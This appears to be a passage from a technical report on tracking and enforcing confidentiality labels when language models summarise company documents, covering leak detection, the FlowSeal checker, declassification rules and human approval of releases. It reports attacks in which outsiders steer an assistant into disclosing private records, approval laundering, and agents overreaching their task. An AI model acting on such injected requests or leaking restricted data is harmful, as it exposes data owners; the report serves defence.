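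The benefit was modest because most inputs to these programs affected the output. Sightline identified 44–66% of the irrelevant inputs, depending on the model, so it would drop about 5–9% of all labels.

Asking a model which inputs mattered has become more reliable since Llama-2, but mainly for large models. Three large models supplied the reference answers, which agreed substantially with one another and with human judgments. The smaller Qwen3-8B, by contrast, gave the same answer, that the input mattered, in almost 99% of cases. Large models are also slow. One of the three used about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds per input, whereas Sightline took 0.1–0.2 seconds per call.

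### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Extra work | Access to the model | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label search (Siddiqui and colleagues) | The new text depends only on documents at or below its label | One check per label tried, plus a new draft | Token probabilities | The text stays safe, but planted distractions can keep the label high |
| RTBAS (Zhong and colleagues) | The same, for each step of an agent | About twice the tokens | Ordinary access, plus a small open model for attention | The text stays safe if the input labels are correct |
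| GIF | A bound on the effect of tiny changes | Several passes per output token | Weights, or a small substitute | Detects many attacks, with no guaranteed rate |
| Sightline (Xu and colleagues) | A chosen average rate of misses | One pass per call | Weights, or an open substitute | The rate may not hold |
| Introspection | None | One question to the model | Ordinary access | An attacker can mislead the model |

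A company can combine a fast estimate with the stronger guarantee. It could use Sightline or a model judge to guess which documents the briefing needs, join their labels, and have the model rewrite the briefing using only documents at or below that join. An attacker who manipulates the estimate could then spoil the briefing or learn a little from its label, but the text would contain nothing from the memo. The estimate therefore needs to be accurate enough to produce useful briefings, but it doesn't need to be secure to protect the text's contents.

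If Ben has already approved the exact wording or sent the briefing, it can't be rewritten. The original should then keep the join of the labels on everything the model read, unless someone with authority lowers that label. That person can still use an estimate to choose which passages to check. Cai and colleagues built their tracker for a similar purpose, to audit an agent's logs after the event.

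## Labelling text by what it says

Estimating influence requires a record of what the model read. Often nobody has one, for example when an employee pastes a paragraph from an old email into a report and asks an outside chatbot to tidy it. Software can then examine only the text itself. Companies already use data loss prevention software to check human-written documents this way, and the same methods apply to summaries. They work less well on summaries because a paraphrase can reveal restricted information without containing the original wording that the software searches for.

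### What each method can see

The acquisition memo contains the sentence "The company will offer $40 million for Halden in September." A model might paraphrase it as "We plan to buy our castings supplier this autumn." Emma knows from the newsletter that Halden supplies castings, so she would learn nearly as much from the paraphrase as from the original.

The oldest method is to match patterns, which are rules that describe a string of characters, such as a card number or the word "Halden" near a dollar amount. The Halden pattern finds the memo's sentence but misses the paraphrase, which has neither the name nor the amount. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tried 48 patterns on 1,000 synthetic documents. The patterns correctly classified 84% of the documents containing passwords or keys, but none of the medical or confidential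 ones, which have no fixed format to match.

Document fingerprinting compares a text with files the company holds. The software splits each restricted file into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a short code computed from each run. The memo's sentence has ten words, which make six runs. If a model changes only "offer" to "bid", two of the six still match, which could be enough to trigger an alarm. The paraphrase shares no run with the memo.

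A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases are typical of sensitive documents. It needs no copy of the memo and might flag both sentences because they resemble merger plans. It would probably also flag a newspaper report about another company's merger.

Embedding similarity compares meanings. A model computes one embedding for each whole text, giving similar numbers to texts with related meanings, and the software compares the embeddings a and b:

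```
similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)
```

The paraphrase should score well above an unrelated sentence. But the score depends more on the topic than on what a reader would learn, so a harmless remark about castings might also score high. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, the score is a poor indicator of leaks in short or restructured texts.

Cai and colleagues therefore combine embeddings with a search for shared wording and a test of whether the agent would have acted differently without the source. On their own set of 400 scenarios, the combination found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to risky actions, and 92% of its alarms were correct.

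A model judge is a language model asked a question about the text, such as whether it reveals anything confidential. It can interpret the paraphrase, but without the memo it can't determine whether the purchase is secret or was reported in last week's newspapers.

The table gives the results one would expect from each method (these are not measurements):

| Method | Memo's sentence | Paraphrase | Likely false alarm |
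|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for "Halden" | Found | Missed | The newsletter's item on Halden's prize |
| Fingerprint of the memo | Found | Missed | A stock phrase that the memo shares with other files |
| Trained classifier | Probably found | Perhaps found | News of another merger |
| Embedding similarity | Found | Probably found | A remark about castings |
| Model judge without the memo | Probably found | Perhaps found | A plan that is already public |
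| Model judge with the memo | Found | Probably found | A text that only mentions the memo's title |

Companies often combine methods. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's filter for text sent to outside AI providers. The filter uses patterns and a trained detector that considers the surrounding words, since the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the use, it blocks the request, masks the sensitive words, or swaps them for realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. Masking works well for card numbers but does little for paraphrased secrets, where no single word is sensitive.

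### How accurately software judges sensitivity

Many sensitive documents contain their own labels, which can easily inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. A simple classifier based on word counts was 99% accurate on the raw cables, but 86% accurate on a set of 16,000 cables without leftover classification marks such as (S) at the start of a paragraph. A language model's summary would normally have no such marks, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

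The best classifier in that test, an early language model called BERT, reached 89%. It recognised 87% of the sensitive cables, and 92% of the cables it flagged were sensitive. About half the cables were sensitive, which is probably a much higher share than in most companies' summaries.

Single sentences are harder to judge. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) asked two models to pick out sentences that US law lets the government withhold because they record internal advice before a decision. The 4,502 sentences came from real White House documents, and 29% of them qualified. At its highest recall, each model found about 80% of the qualifying sentences, and only about 55% of the sentences it flagged qualified. For the smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, that means about 260 missed sentences and 870 wrongly flagged ones.

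Larooij and Graus prioritise recall, and they found that the prompt strongly affected it. Qwen3.5 9B's recall ranged from 40% to 80%, and was lowest with a majority vote over up to three model calls.

Some general-purpose models flag far too many safe documents. In Dobrovolskyi's test, four commercial models from 2025 flagged 22–63% of the safe documents, compared with 2% for a model trained for the task. The test favoured the trained model because it used the categories that model had learned and included safe documents written to look dangerous. The trained model's overall accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than the best commercial model's on this test, but only 7 points higher on 500 documents from public collections.

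*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) likewise found that models overrate how much protection things need under a German security standard. An auditor told the researchers that people also choose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

A label may also need a list of readers, and models are much worse at writing those. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) had six models label 105 artificial documents, most containing the kind of restricted information a clinic would hold. The models chose the right sensitivity category for 78–86% of the documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles, such as doctor or billing specialist, for as few as 23%. When a model labelled the same documents five times, its decisions about who could open each document changed in between 13 and 124 of 2,520 cases, depending on the model and its settings.

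The 23% depends on lists that the researchers wrote themselves, and another clinic might have chosen differently. But that supports their explanation that a document provides evidence of what it contains, not of who should receive it. A model can identify the budget as being about money, but the budget doesn't include the reason Carla may read it and Dev may not.

Thornton and colleagues also tested the models on 214 disclosures from court cases about US medical privacy law. The most accurate configuration was right 88% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. If the other 194 were all lawful, a program that allowed everything would have scored 91%.

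### Private details that survive a summary

Summaries leave out much of their source, but in tests, models still kept many private details. The measured rates depend heavily on what counts as private.

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, put invented personal details into anonymised hospital records and refugee cases, then had models summarise them. GPT-4o included at least one private detail in 99.9% of its hospital summaries, and still did so in 71% when instructed to leave such details out. The share of the source's private words that reached the summary fell proportionally more, from 20% to 3%.

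The first two figures exaggerate the problem, because the count includes dates and words like "she". Human raters were far more lenient. They read two of the most careful models' summaries of 100 documents and found details from the source in only five summaries, all by a fine-tuned Llama model. They found none in DeepSeek-Chat's, although the automatic count for that model was at least 21% with every prompt. Two doctors who wrote summaries for comparison occasionally revealed the patient's gender, but nothing else. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

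Planting a random code in the source avoids arguments about what is private. In *CanaryBench* (2026), software grouped 3,000 artificial conversations by topic and summarised each group. Of the groups that contained planted codes, 96% leaked at least one. A high rate was to be expected because the summaries copied passages directly from the conversations. Removing text that matched known patterns and withholding summaries of small groups eliminated the measured leaks but also cut the number of published summaries from 54 to 32.

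Summaries in a model's own words leak fewer codes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid codes in chat histories and then tried to extract them from an assistant that remembered the chats:

| What the assistant stored | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own messages | 73% | 70% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% |
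| One sentence per chat | 27% | 2% |

Both tests count only exact copies, so they miss secrets that a model rewords. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in language models, warns that measures of shared wording have this problem. Real secrets may also survive more often than these figures suggest, because a model is probably more likely to keep a $40 million offer than a meaningless code.

### Comparing a text with its sources

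Patterns, classifiers and model judges are more useful when the software knows which secret to look for. FlowSeal, the defence proposed in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, first tracks which restricted records may be involved and then gives those records to a checker. It protects an assistant that has access to someone's email, calendar and documents:

1. Before the assistant starts, the owner or the software registers each sensitive record, with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it.
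2. When the assistant reads something, the software notes which registered records it contains. Anything the assistant derives from several records inherits the restrictions of all of them.
3. Program code outside the model intercepts every message, edit and share. It lets those for trusted recipients through and blocks those for recipients on a blacklist.
4. For anyone else, the code collects the records that the assistant may have used and this recipient may not see. If there are none, the message goes out.
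5. Otherwise, a separate model receives those records and the proposed message, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. After a block, the assistant can rewrite the message or ask the owner for permission.

The checker gives no reasons, because a reason could reveal what is in the record. It also doesn't see the conversation, so an outsider can convince the assistant that a disclosure is routine without convincing the checker.

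The records make paraphrase easier to detect because the checker no longer has to guess what is secret. It only has to decide whether "We plan to buy our castings supplier this autumn" could derive from a memo about an offer for Halden in September. To do that, it also needs the fact that Halden supplies castings, which is in the newsletter but not in the memo. Step 4 would leave out the newsletter because everyone may read it. A company could address this by registering, with each secret, a short note on what would give it away.

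The developers tested FlowSeal in simulated apps on 105 scenarios in which an outsider tries to get private information from the assistant. They ran each scenario three times and had another model judge what leaked. They also devised three new attacks that make a disclosure look like ordinary work. These attacks obtained 44–76% of the private items from an assistant protected only by an elaborate prompt about consent, and 0.5–2.3% from one protected by FlowSeal. Attacks from earlier research obtained at most 3.3% from the assistant protected by FlowSeal.

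To see how much depends on the checker, the developers replaced it with a fixed answer and repeated one of the attacks:

| Checker | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The second row shows roughly what tracking achieves alone in a test where every recipient was unknown and the owner ignored requests for permission. FlowSeal is therefore usable only because the checker clears texts that tracking would have stopped. The best prompt-based defence completed slightly more of the harmless tasks (75.9%) but leaked far more.

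FlowSeal added about 1.7 cents to the 9.2-cent cost of a run and made the run 37% slower. With FlowSeal, the assistant also shared too little when the owner was willing to consent. It delivered 33% of the requested records, compared with 61–86% under four other defences, apparently because it asked for permission less often.

A determined attacker might cause more leaks than these rates suggest, because the new attacks targeted defences that rely on prompts, not the checker. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal leaked none of the private items and an earlier defence leaked 35%, but the test counted only word-for-word leaks. The developers say paraphrase is the checker's main weakness. The checker also can't protect a record that nobody has registered, and one private health detail leaked this way.

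### When secrets are rare

The usefulness of a checker depends on how many texts are restricted as well as on its error rates. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company produces 10,000 summaries, of which 500 contain restricted information. Its checker has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 475 | 25 | 500 |
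| Harmless | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 760 | 9,240 | 10,000 |

The checker misses 25 restricted summaries and wrongly flags 285 harmless ones, so 37.5% of its alarms are false. If only 50 of the 10,000 summaries were restricted, the same checker would miss two or three, but 86% of its alarms would be false. Staff who find that most alarms are false may stop taking them seriously.

The classifiers tested on real documents were less accurate than this invented one. BERT's results on the diplomatic cables imply a false-alarm rate of about 8%. With BERT's error rates, the company would miss 67 of 500 restricted summaries and get about 770 false alarms.

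### When a check may lower a label

Now suppose all 10,000 summaries have inherited the label Highly Confidential. A check that can only raise labels or block texts leaves every label in place, including those on the 9,500 summaries that need no restriction. A check that can also lower labels correctly releases 9,215 of those 9,500 but wrongly releases 25 others.

The argument for allowing this is that a company can't work if every text derived from a restricted source stays restricted. The test of FlowSeal with a checker that always blocked suggests this is true. Having people review all 10,000 summaries would be slow, and people make mistakes too.

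Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *SafeFlow*, a defence for groups of cooperating agents. A model's explanation can add evidence of danger, but it "cannot clear a taint". Fixed rules allow a risky action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised. In tests on four sets of harmful tasks, 9–17% of attacks succeeded against SafeFlow, compared with 63–75% without a defence. SafeFlow wrongly stopped 5–7% of harmless tasks. The attacks included running dangerous code as well as leaking data, so these figures aren't comparable with FlowSeal's. The system still depends on a model's judgment, because a model helps to assign the marks and a missing mark can't block anything.

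People can choose what to submit, which is a stronger reason for caution. If each new draft of a restricted text has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten drafts passes is about 40%. If the check can only raise labels, a user gains nothing by trying again, because the text keeps its inherited label.

A company should therefore let any content check raise a label or block a text. A check should lower a label only if it can compare the text with every restricted source that tracking has found, and if the owners of those sources have accepted its measured miss rate in advance. The company should also limit the number of attempts to get a label lowered, and take the list of readers from the sources, not from a model. Even then, a check should lower labels only on information whose occasional release the company can tolerate. A few misses may be acceptable in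 summaries of routine budget reports, but a single miss could reveal the offer for Halden, so a person should decide whether to lower the label on anything that draws on the memo.

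## Lowering a label on purpose

Emma needs to know that nobody may travel until October, but that fact appears only in the budget, which she isn't allowed to read. Better tracking won't help her, because a sentence about the travel ban does come from the budget. Someone has to declassify the fact, which means deciding that she may have it anyway.

Most useful systems need some declassification. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's 2009 survey of the theory, gives the example of a password check. Even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong, so a system that released nothing about its passwords couldn't tell users whether they had logged in.

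### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for declassification by four questions:

| Question | A possible rule for the travel ban |
|---|---|
| What may the system release? | Whether staff may travel, and from when |
| Who may release it? | Ben, who owns the budget, or Ana |
| Where in the system? | Only in a release step outside the model |
| When? | After the managers have agreed the budget |

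A rule that covers only one of these can fail. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a card number with each purchase. The rule doesn't determine who picks the digits, so an attacker can request different digits each time and collect the whole number. A rule that allowed one sentence from the budget in each briefing would have the same flaw.

The "what" question has a precise form. Let b₁ and b₂ be any two versions of the budget, with everything else unchanged. If Emma may learn only the travel rule, then

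```
if travel(b₁) = travel(b₂)
then briefing(b₁) = briefing(b₂)
```

Noninterference would require the same briefing for every budget. This weaker condition lets the briefing depend on the travel rule but on nothing else in the budget, so the briefing must stay the same if the overspend changes from 4% to 9%. The condition therefore prevents a briefing from releasing unapproved information along with what was approved.

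The condition limits what information is released, however it is worded. A rule that permits releasing a value in a reversible form also permits releasing the value itself. For example, anyone who knows the exchange rate can work out the dollar offer for Halden from the same offer in euros.

Existing systems differ most in who decides whether to lower a label. FlowSeal uses a separate model call to decide, while Office by default lets users lower a label after giving a reason. A system can also declassify information unintentionally, for instance if it gives a quarantined model's yes-or-no answer a lower label than the document the model read.

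### Keeping attackers out of the decision

An attacker who can't read a secret may still be able to make the system release it. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a property that rules this out, and Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, later developed a way to check programs for it. Declassification is robust if attackers can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. Their simplest example has a secret z and a public variable y:

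```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Suppose x determines whether the secret in z is released. An attacker who can set x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls which secret comes out. The release is robust if the attacker can do neither.

More formally, for any two attacks a and a′ and any two sets of secrets, if an attacker using a can't tell the two sets apart, then an attacker using a′ can't either. Since doing nothing counts as an attack, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

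For an agent, the integrity label of the context shows whether an attacker could have steered a release. If an outsider's email asks for "an update on suppliers" and the agent then posts a sentence about Halden, that release isn't robust, even if Ben would have been happy to post the same sentence. A robust release can still be unwise. If Ben sends the memo to all staff by mistake, the release is robust because no attacker influenced him.

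Endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Myers and colleagues give the example of a shop that lets an untrusted customer choose which of two secrets to buy. The choice affects what the shop releases, but the program can endorse it because the shop doesn't mind which secret the customer picks. The proof then treats the endorsed value as if it could be anything, so the release has to be acceptable for either choice.

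In Garby and colleagues' system, endorsing data such as a secret password doesn't make it less secret. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached that step. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger the endorsement and then the release.

### A policy for posting to a channel

Microsoft published a working example in June 2026, a policy that decides whether an agent may post a message to a Teams channel. The software goes through these rules in order:

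1. It reads the integrity label of the agent's context. If the context is trusted, it allows the message.
2. Otherwise, it gets the list of people who may read the message's content and the list of people in the channel. If every member is a permitted reader, it allows the message.
3. If some members aren't permitted readers, it asks the user and identifies those members.
4. If it can't apply these rules, for example because it can't get the member list, it denies the message.

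Suppose the channel's members are Ana, Ben, Carla and Emma:

| What the agent has read | Permitted readers | Members not permitted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter and an outside web page | All five employees | None | Allow |
| All three company documents and the web page | Ana, Ben | Carla, Emma | Ask |
| All three company documents | Ana, Ben | Carla, Emma | Allow |

In the last row, the context is trusted, so the first rule applies before the software compares the lists, and the software sends Emma the full briefing, including the offer for Halden, without prompting the user. Microsoft describes the policy as enforcing robust declassification, and no attacker could have caused the release in this row. But applying the first rule means assuming that the user wanted everyone in the channel to read the message and that the model put nothing extra in it.

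A company that also worries about mistakes should delete the first rule, so that the system always asks when a member isn't a permitted reader. The company might also refuse the message in the second row instead of asking. An attacker could have influenced that text through the web page, so by approving it Ben would endorse the text as well as declassify it, and he may not notice that he is doing both.

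### Approving one text, once

An approval can cover one message or many. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex offer both one-off approvals and approvals that last for a session or longer. A session-long approval to post in the channel would also cover messages the agent hasn't written yet.

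The release in Zhang's Agent libOS is much narrower. When a person approves a transmission, the software ties the approval to:

- the agent process and the operation it asked for
- the recipient
- a digest of the message, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text
- the versions and labels of the sources
- a deadline

The approval works once, and the agent can't pass it to another agent. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the software counts the approval as used and doesn't send the message again. The approval can't make untrusted data count as trusted. Permanently lowering a stored item's label requires a separate permission, which the model's memory tools can't request.

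The digest matters because a rewrite is a new text. Suppose Ben approves "No travel until October", and the agent then rewrites it as "No travel until October, once the September purchase is complete." The model wrote the second version with the memo in its context, so Ben's approval of the first doesn't show that the second is safe. If approvals carried over to rewrites, someone could get a harmless draft approved and then change it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out.

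The source versions matter because the reasons for an approval can change. If Ben revises the budget on Thursday and extends the travel ban because of planned redundancies, the sentence he approved on Wednesday is out of date, and its replacement may be more sensitive.

Some releases are simple enough for ordinary software to check. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value such as a time interval or a choice from a fixed list. Trusted code then converts the value to a standard form, checks it and issues a release for one destination. Free-text explanations can't be released this way. The design controls which untrusted values may influence an agent's actions, so in this report's terms it is closer to endorsement. A company could use the same method for secrecy, for instance by releasing only the month when travel resumes.

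### Rewriting a text for release

If a text contains too much restricted information to approve for a lower label, someone can remove or obscure that information. Redaction deletes words or replaces them with placeholders. Generalisation makes them vaguer, so that "$40 million" becomes "a large sum". A language model can also rewrite the whole text and leave the secret out. Each result still derives from the restricted source, so its label should depend on what restricted information a reader could recover from it.

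Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, ran the test closest to a company's needs. They took 514 texts, two thirds of them emails from the energy company Enron, and wrote policies on what to keep confidential. They then divided the texts into 8,053 facts and had a model judge which ones a reader could still infer after redaction:

| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
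| Deleting sensitive words, 11 models | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| One rewrite by GPT-5 | 72% | 49% |
| Two rewrites by GPT-5 mini | 81% | 38% |

Even the best result for secrecy, in the last row, left about one in five sensitive facts in the text. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Readers can also combine a redacted text with public information. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, then asked models to name the people, usually with web search. They tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had named the person. On average, the models identified the person 75% of the time in the original interviews and 62% after software masked names and other standard identifiers. At least one model still succeeded on 85% of the masked interviews. A job, a project and a time span can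 identify someone without a name, just as "our castings supplier" identifies Halden.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the average to 34%, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In a small trial reported in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a model recovered 1.5% of the values hidden behind visible placeholders and none of those replaced by realistic substitutes. But false details are unsuitable for a briefing that people will act on. Naming another supplier instead of Halden, for example, could start a rumour about the wrong company.

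Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared more ways of rewriting, using 53 real interviews whose subjects an earlier attack had identified. The ranges in the middle column cover three attacking models:

| Method | Interviews re-identified | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking standard identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
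| One rewrite, short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a model attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, their own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA begins with a model that searches the web for details that could identify this particular person. Another model rewrites the text until an attacker model can no longer infer those details. The software then generates several replacements for the changed passages and chooses among them mainly by how little they reveal. When AURA protected only eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, attackers identified 3–14 people. Most of the privacy gain therefore came from finding what would identify each person. For the memo, that means telling the rewriting model that "castings" points to Halden.

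These two studies measured whether attackers could find a person's name, not whether they could find a business secret. They also tested only today's attackers, but a released text stays available to later and better ones. A person should therefore review a model's rewrite before its label is lowered.

### Limits that a proof can give

Differential privacy can limit how much a secret affects a rewritten text. The definition is the one used for training data, except that D and D′ are now two versions of a document, with and without certain sensitive words. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, generate a paraphrase this way:

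1. Software marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and amounts.
2. For each new token, the model calculates the probabilities once with all the marked words blanked out, and once for each group with only that group restored.
3. For each group, the software mixes the two sets of probabilities:

```
p = λ · p(group restored) + (1 − λ) · p(all blanked)
```

4. It picks the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps p within a fixed distance of the blanked version. It then averages the results over the groups and draws the next token.

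What ε means in practice is easiest to see with a guess. Suppose an attacker thinks five suppliers equally likely to be the target, and δ is zero. It follows from the definition that after reading the paraphrase, the attacker can give the right supplier a probability of at most

```
1 / (1 + 4e^(−2ε))
```

This limit is 20% when ε is 0, 65% when ε is 1 and 93% when ε is 2. Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001. With their settings, the standard formula for ε adds ln(1/δ), or about 6.9, to the amount contributed by the mixing. When ε is 6.9, the limit is over 99.99%, so the stated guarantee hardly restricts a guess among five names. The actual leak may be far smaller, but a company would have to test to find out.

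The proof also assumes that the software has marked every sensitive word and that one group reveals nothing about another. If the software marks "Halden" but not "castings", the proof doesn't cover what "castings" reveals. Generating each token takes one model run per group plus one more, though these can run in parallel. Other methods need more computation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) reports that the best earlier method for long texts needed at least 100 times the computation of ordinary generation to produce usable output.

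An older approach adds noise to each word separately. In Li and colleagues' tests, the strictest setting of one such method prevented every identification but kept none of the useful information. Weaker settings leave traces of the original text in the surrounding words. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes how an attacker can use a language model to restore the text from those traces.

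### How well people review releases

Most of these designs end by asking a person for approval, and people often approve things they shouldn't. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), permission prompts showed participants 745 actions that went beyond the agent's task, and participants approved 371 of them, or about half. The approval rate ranged from 40% to 67%, depending on how the system chose which actions to ask about.

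One cause is the number of approval questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had switched to approving everything automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue, in which users get used to prompts and stop reading them, as a core weakness of this kind of control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about more actions can make a system less safe, because each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. That result comes from a mathematical model of fatigue, not from observing people, but it suggests saving questions for releases that matter.

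Frequent approval is also poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit or haste. If Ben has approved ten briefings in a row, the software shouldn't conclude that it can approve the eleventh for him.

The other cause is that prompts leave out what the reviewer needs. In 31 of the 290 file incidents, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A release prompt that only asked "Post message to channel?" would have the same flaw. Microsoft recommends showing what data the message would share more widely, who would receive it, and where any untrusted data came from. The reviewer also needs the exact text and its restricted sources. Even this may not be enough, because the danger can depend on information outside the message. Like FlowSeal's checker, Ben can't judge the sentence about making more castings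 without the newsletter's item on Halden, so the software should show him that too.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to find out whether reviewers still catch them. A company could occasionally add a line from the memo to a draft, as long as the software never sends that draft. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

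### Releasing a General version of the briefing

The company wants a Friday briefing that all five employees can read and that includes the travel ban. It could ask a model to sanitise the full briefing, but then a reviewer would have to search every sentence for traces of the memo. It is safer to declassify the one fact that Emma needs and write a new briefing around it:

1. Ben picks the fact and writes it as a single sentence, "No business travel until October." He does this on his own initiative, not because an email or a web page suggested it to the agent.
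2. Ana reviews the sentence, since Ben wants the briefing to go out and she may read all the sources. The software shows her the exact wording, the passage in the budget, and the two new readers, Dev and Emma. She considers what they could infer. They may guess that money is tight, but not that Operations has overspent by 4%. Dev doesn't have to agree, because nothing in the sentence comes from the memo.
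3. The software saves the sentence as a new note with the label General. It records Ana's name, the date and the version of the budget. The budget stays Confidential, and the full briefing keeps its own label.
4. A fresh model call receives only the newsletter and the note. It doesn't see the full briefing, the budget or the memo, so the join of its inputs is General.
5. Ana and Ben check the result for errors. If it mentions Halden's prize, they leave that in, so that the memo doesn't influence the text.
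6. A content check looks for restricted material, in case someone supplied the wrong file. If it finds nothing, the software sends the briefing to all five.

The following Friday, the model can use the note again without asking Ana. If Ben changes the budget, the software withdraws the note until she approves it against the new budget.

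## Carrying labels across tools, files and agent memory

Ana and Ben still need the full briefing, including the overspend and the offer for Halden. It is labeled Highly Confidential, and only they may read it. The label works only if every program that handles the text passes the label on, and many programs have no place to store it.

### Where one summary goes

Suppose Ben asks an agent for the full briefing on Friday. By Monday the text could have reached all of these places:

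| Place | Where software can keep the label | How the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chat response | In a record beside the message | Ben copies the words and pastes them elsewhere |
| File | In the file's metadata | Ben exports the file to plain text, which has no field for a label |
| Email | In the message's headers | The recipient's mail program ignores a header it doesn't know |
| Search index | In a field beside each passage | The indexing software splits the file and copies only the text |
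| Cache | In the cached entry | The cache looks up answers by question alone |
| Agent memory | In a field beside each item | The agent rewrites an item or merges it with another |
| Second agent | In the metadata of the request | The first agent sends only the text |

A wrong label can be worse than a missing one. If Ben pastes the briefing into a file already labeled General, the software finds a valid label, so nothing triggers a request for another.

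Search indexes for language models usually hold short passages instead of whole files, so the indexing software has to copy the label to each passage. If it copies the briefing's label, even the sentence about the warehouse is limited to Ana and Ben. Assembling the briefing from separately labelled parts avoids this, as long as the software splits it where the parts meet.

A cache keeps answers so that the system doesn't have to compute them twice. If Ben asks "What happened this week?" and Carla then asks the same question, a cache that compares only the wording will give her Ben's briefing, offer included. The software should check the stored readers first, and then treat the answer as a document that the agent has just read:

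```
return the stored answer only if   person ∈ readers(answer)
then                               context label := context label ⊔ label(answer)
```

Each item an agent saves to memory should also carry the context label that applied when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent reads the memo and saves the note "Don't draw attention to Halden." A month later, it writes a briefing from the newsletter and its saved notes, and leaves out Halden's prize. If the note has no label, the context label for the briefing is General, even though the memo influenced the text.

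A stored label can also go out of date, for example when the offer becomes public or Dev leaves the company. A pointer to the memo lets the system look up the current label, but only while the memo exists. A system can store both and use the stored label if the memo has been deleted.

When the agent hands the briefing to a second agent, the software around the model, not the model itself, should attach the label. If the model wrote "This text is General" at the top of its message, the second agent couldn't tell whether that sentence came from a prompt injection.

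### Binding a label to its data

The connection between a label and its data is called a binding. The weakest kind is an ordinary metadata field, which anyone who can edit the file can usually change or delete. Encryption is stronger, because people without the key can't read the file wherever a copy ends up. But a model needs the decrypted text to summarise it, and the encryption doesn't carry over to what the model writes.

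A digital signature can bind a label without hiding the text:

```
signature = Sign(private key, digest(text) + label)
```

Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the text nor the label has changed. If someone replaces Highly Confidential with General, the check fails. Someone could still remove the label and the signature together, so the receiving software has to refuse text that arrives without them. A summary is a new text with a new digest, so the system has to compute a label for it and sign again. If a label was wrong when it was signed, the signature will still be valid.

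NATO defines how to write a confidentiality label in one standardisation agreement between its members, STANAG 4774, and how to attach, or bind, the label to data in another, STANAG 4778. NATO's *NISP Vol3 v15 release*, a list of standards for its members' networks, includes both. A third agreement, STANAG 5636, covers the metadata that helps people find data, and NATO intends the three to work together.

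NATO's binding standard, *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), is meant to keep bindings consistent throughout the life of the information and across organisations. It provides a common way to describe bindings of different types and strengths, which is useful because a recipient has more reason to rely on a signed label than on an editable field. *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, a product in NATO's catalogue, creates and verifies cryptographically bound labels under both standards.

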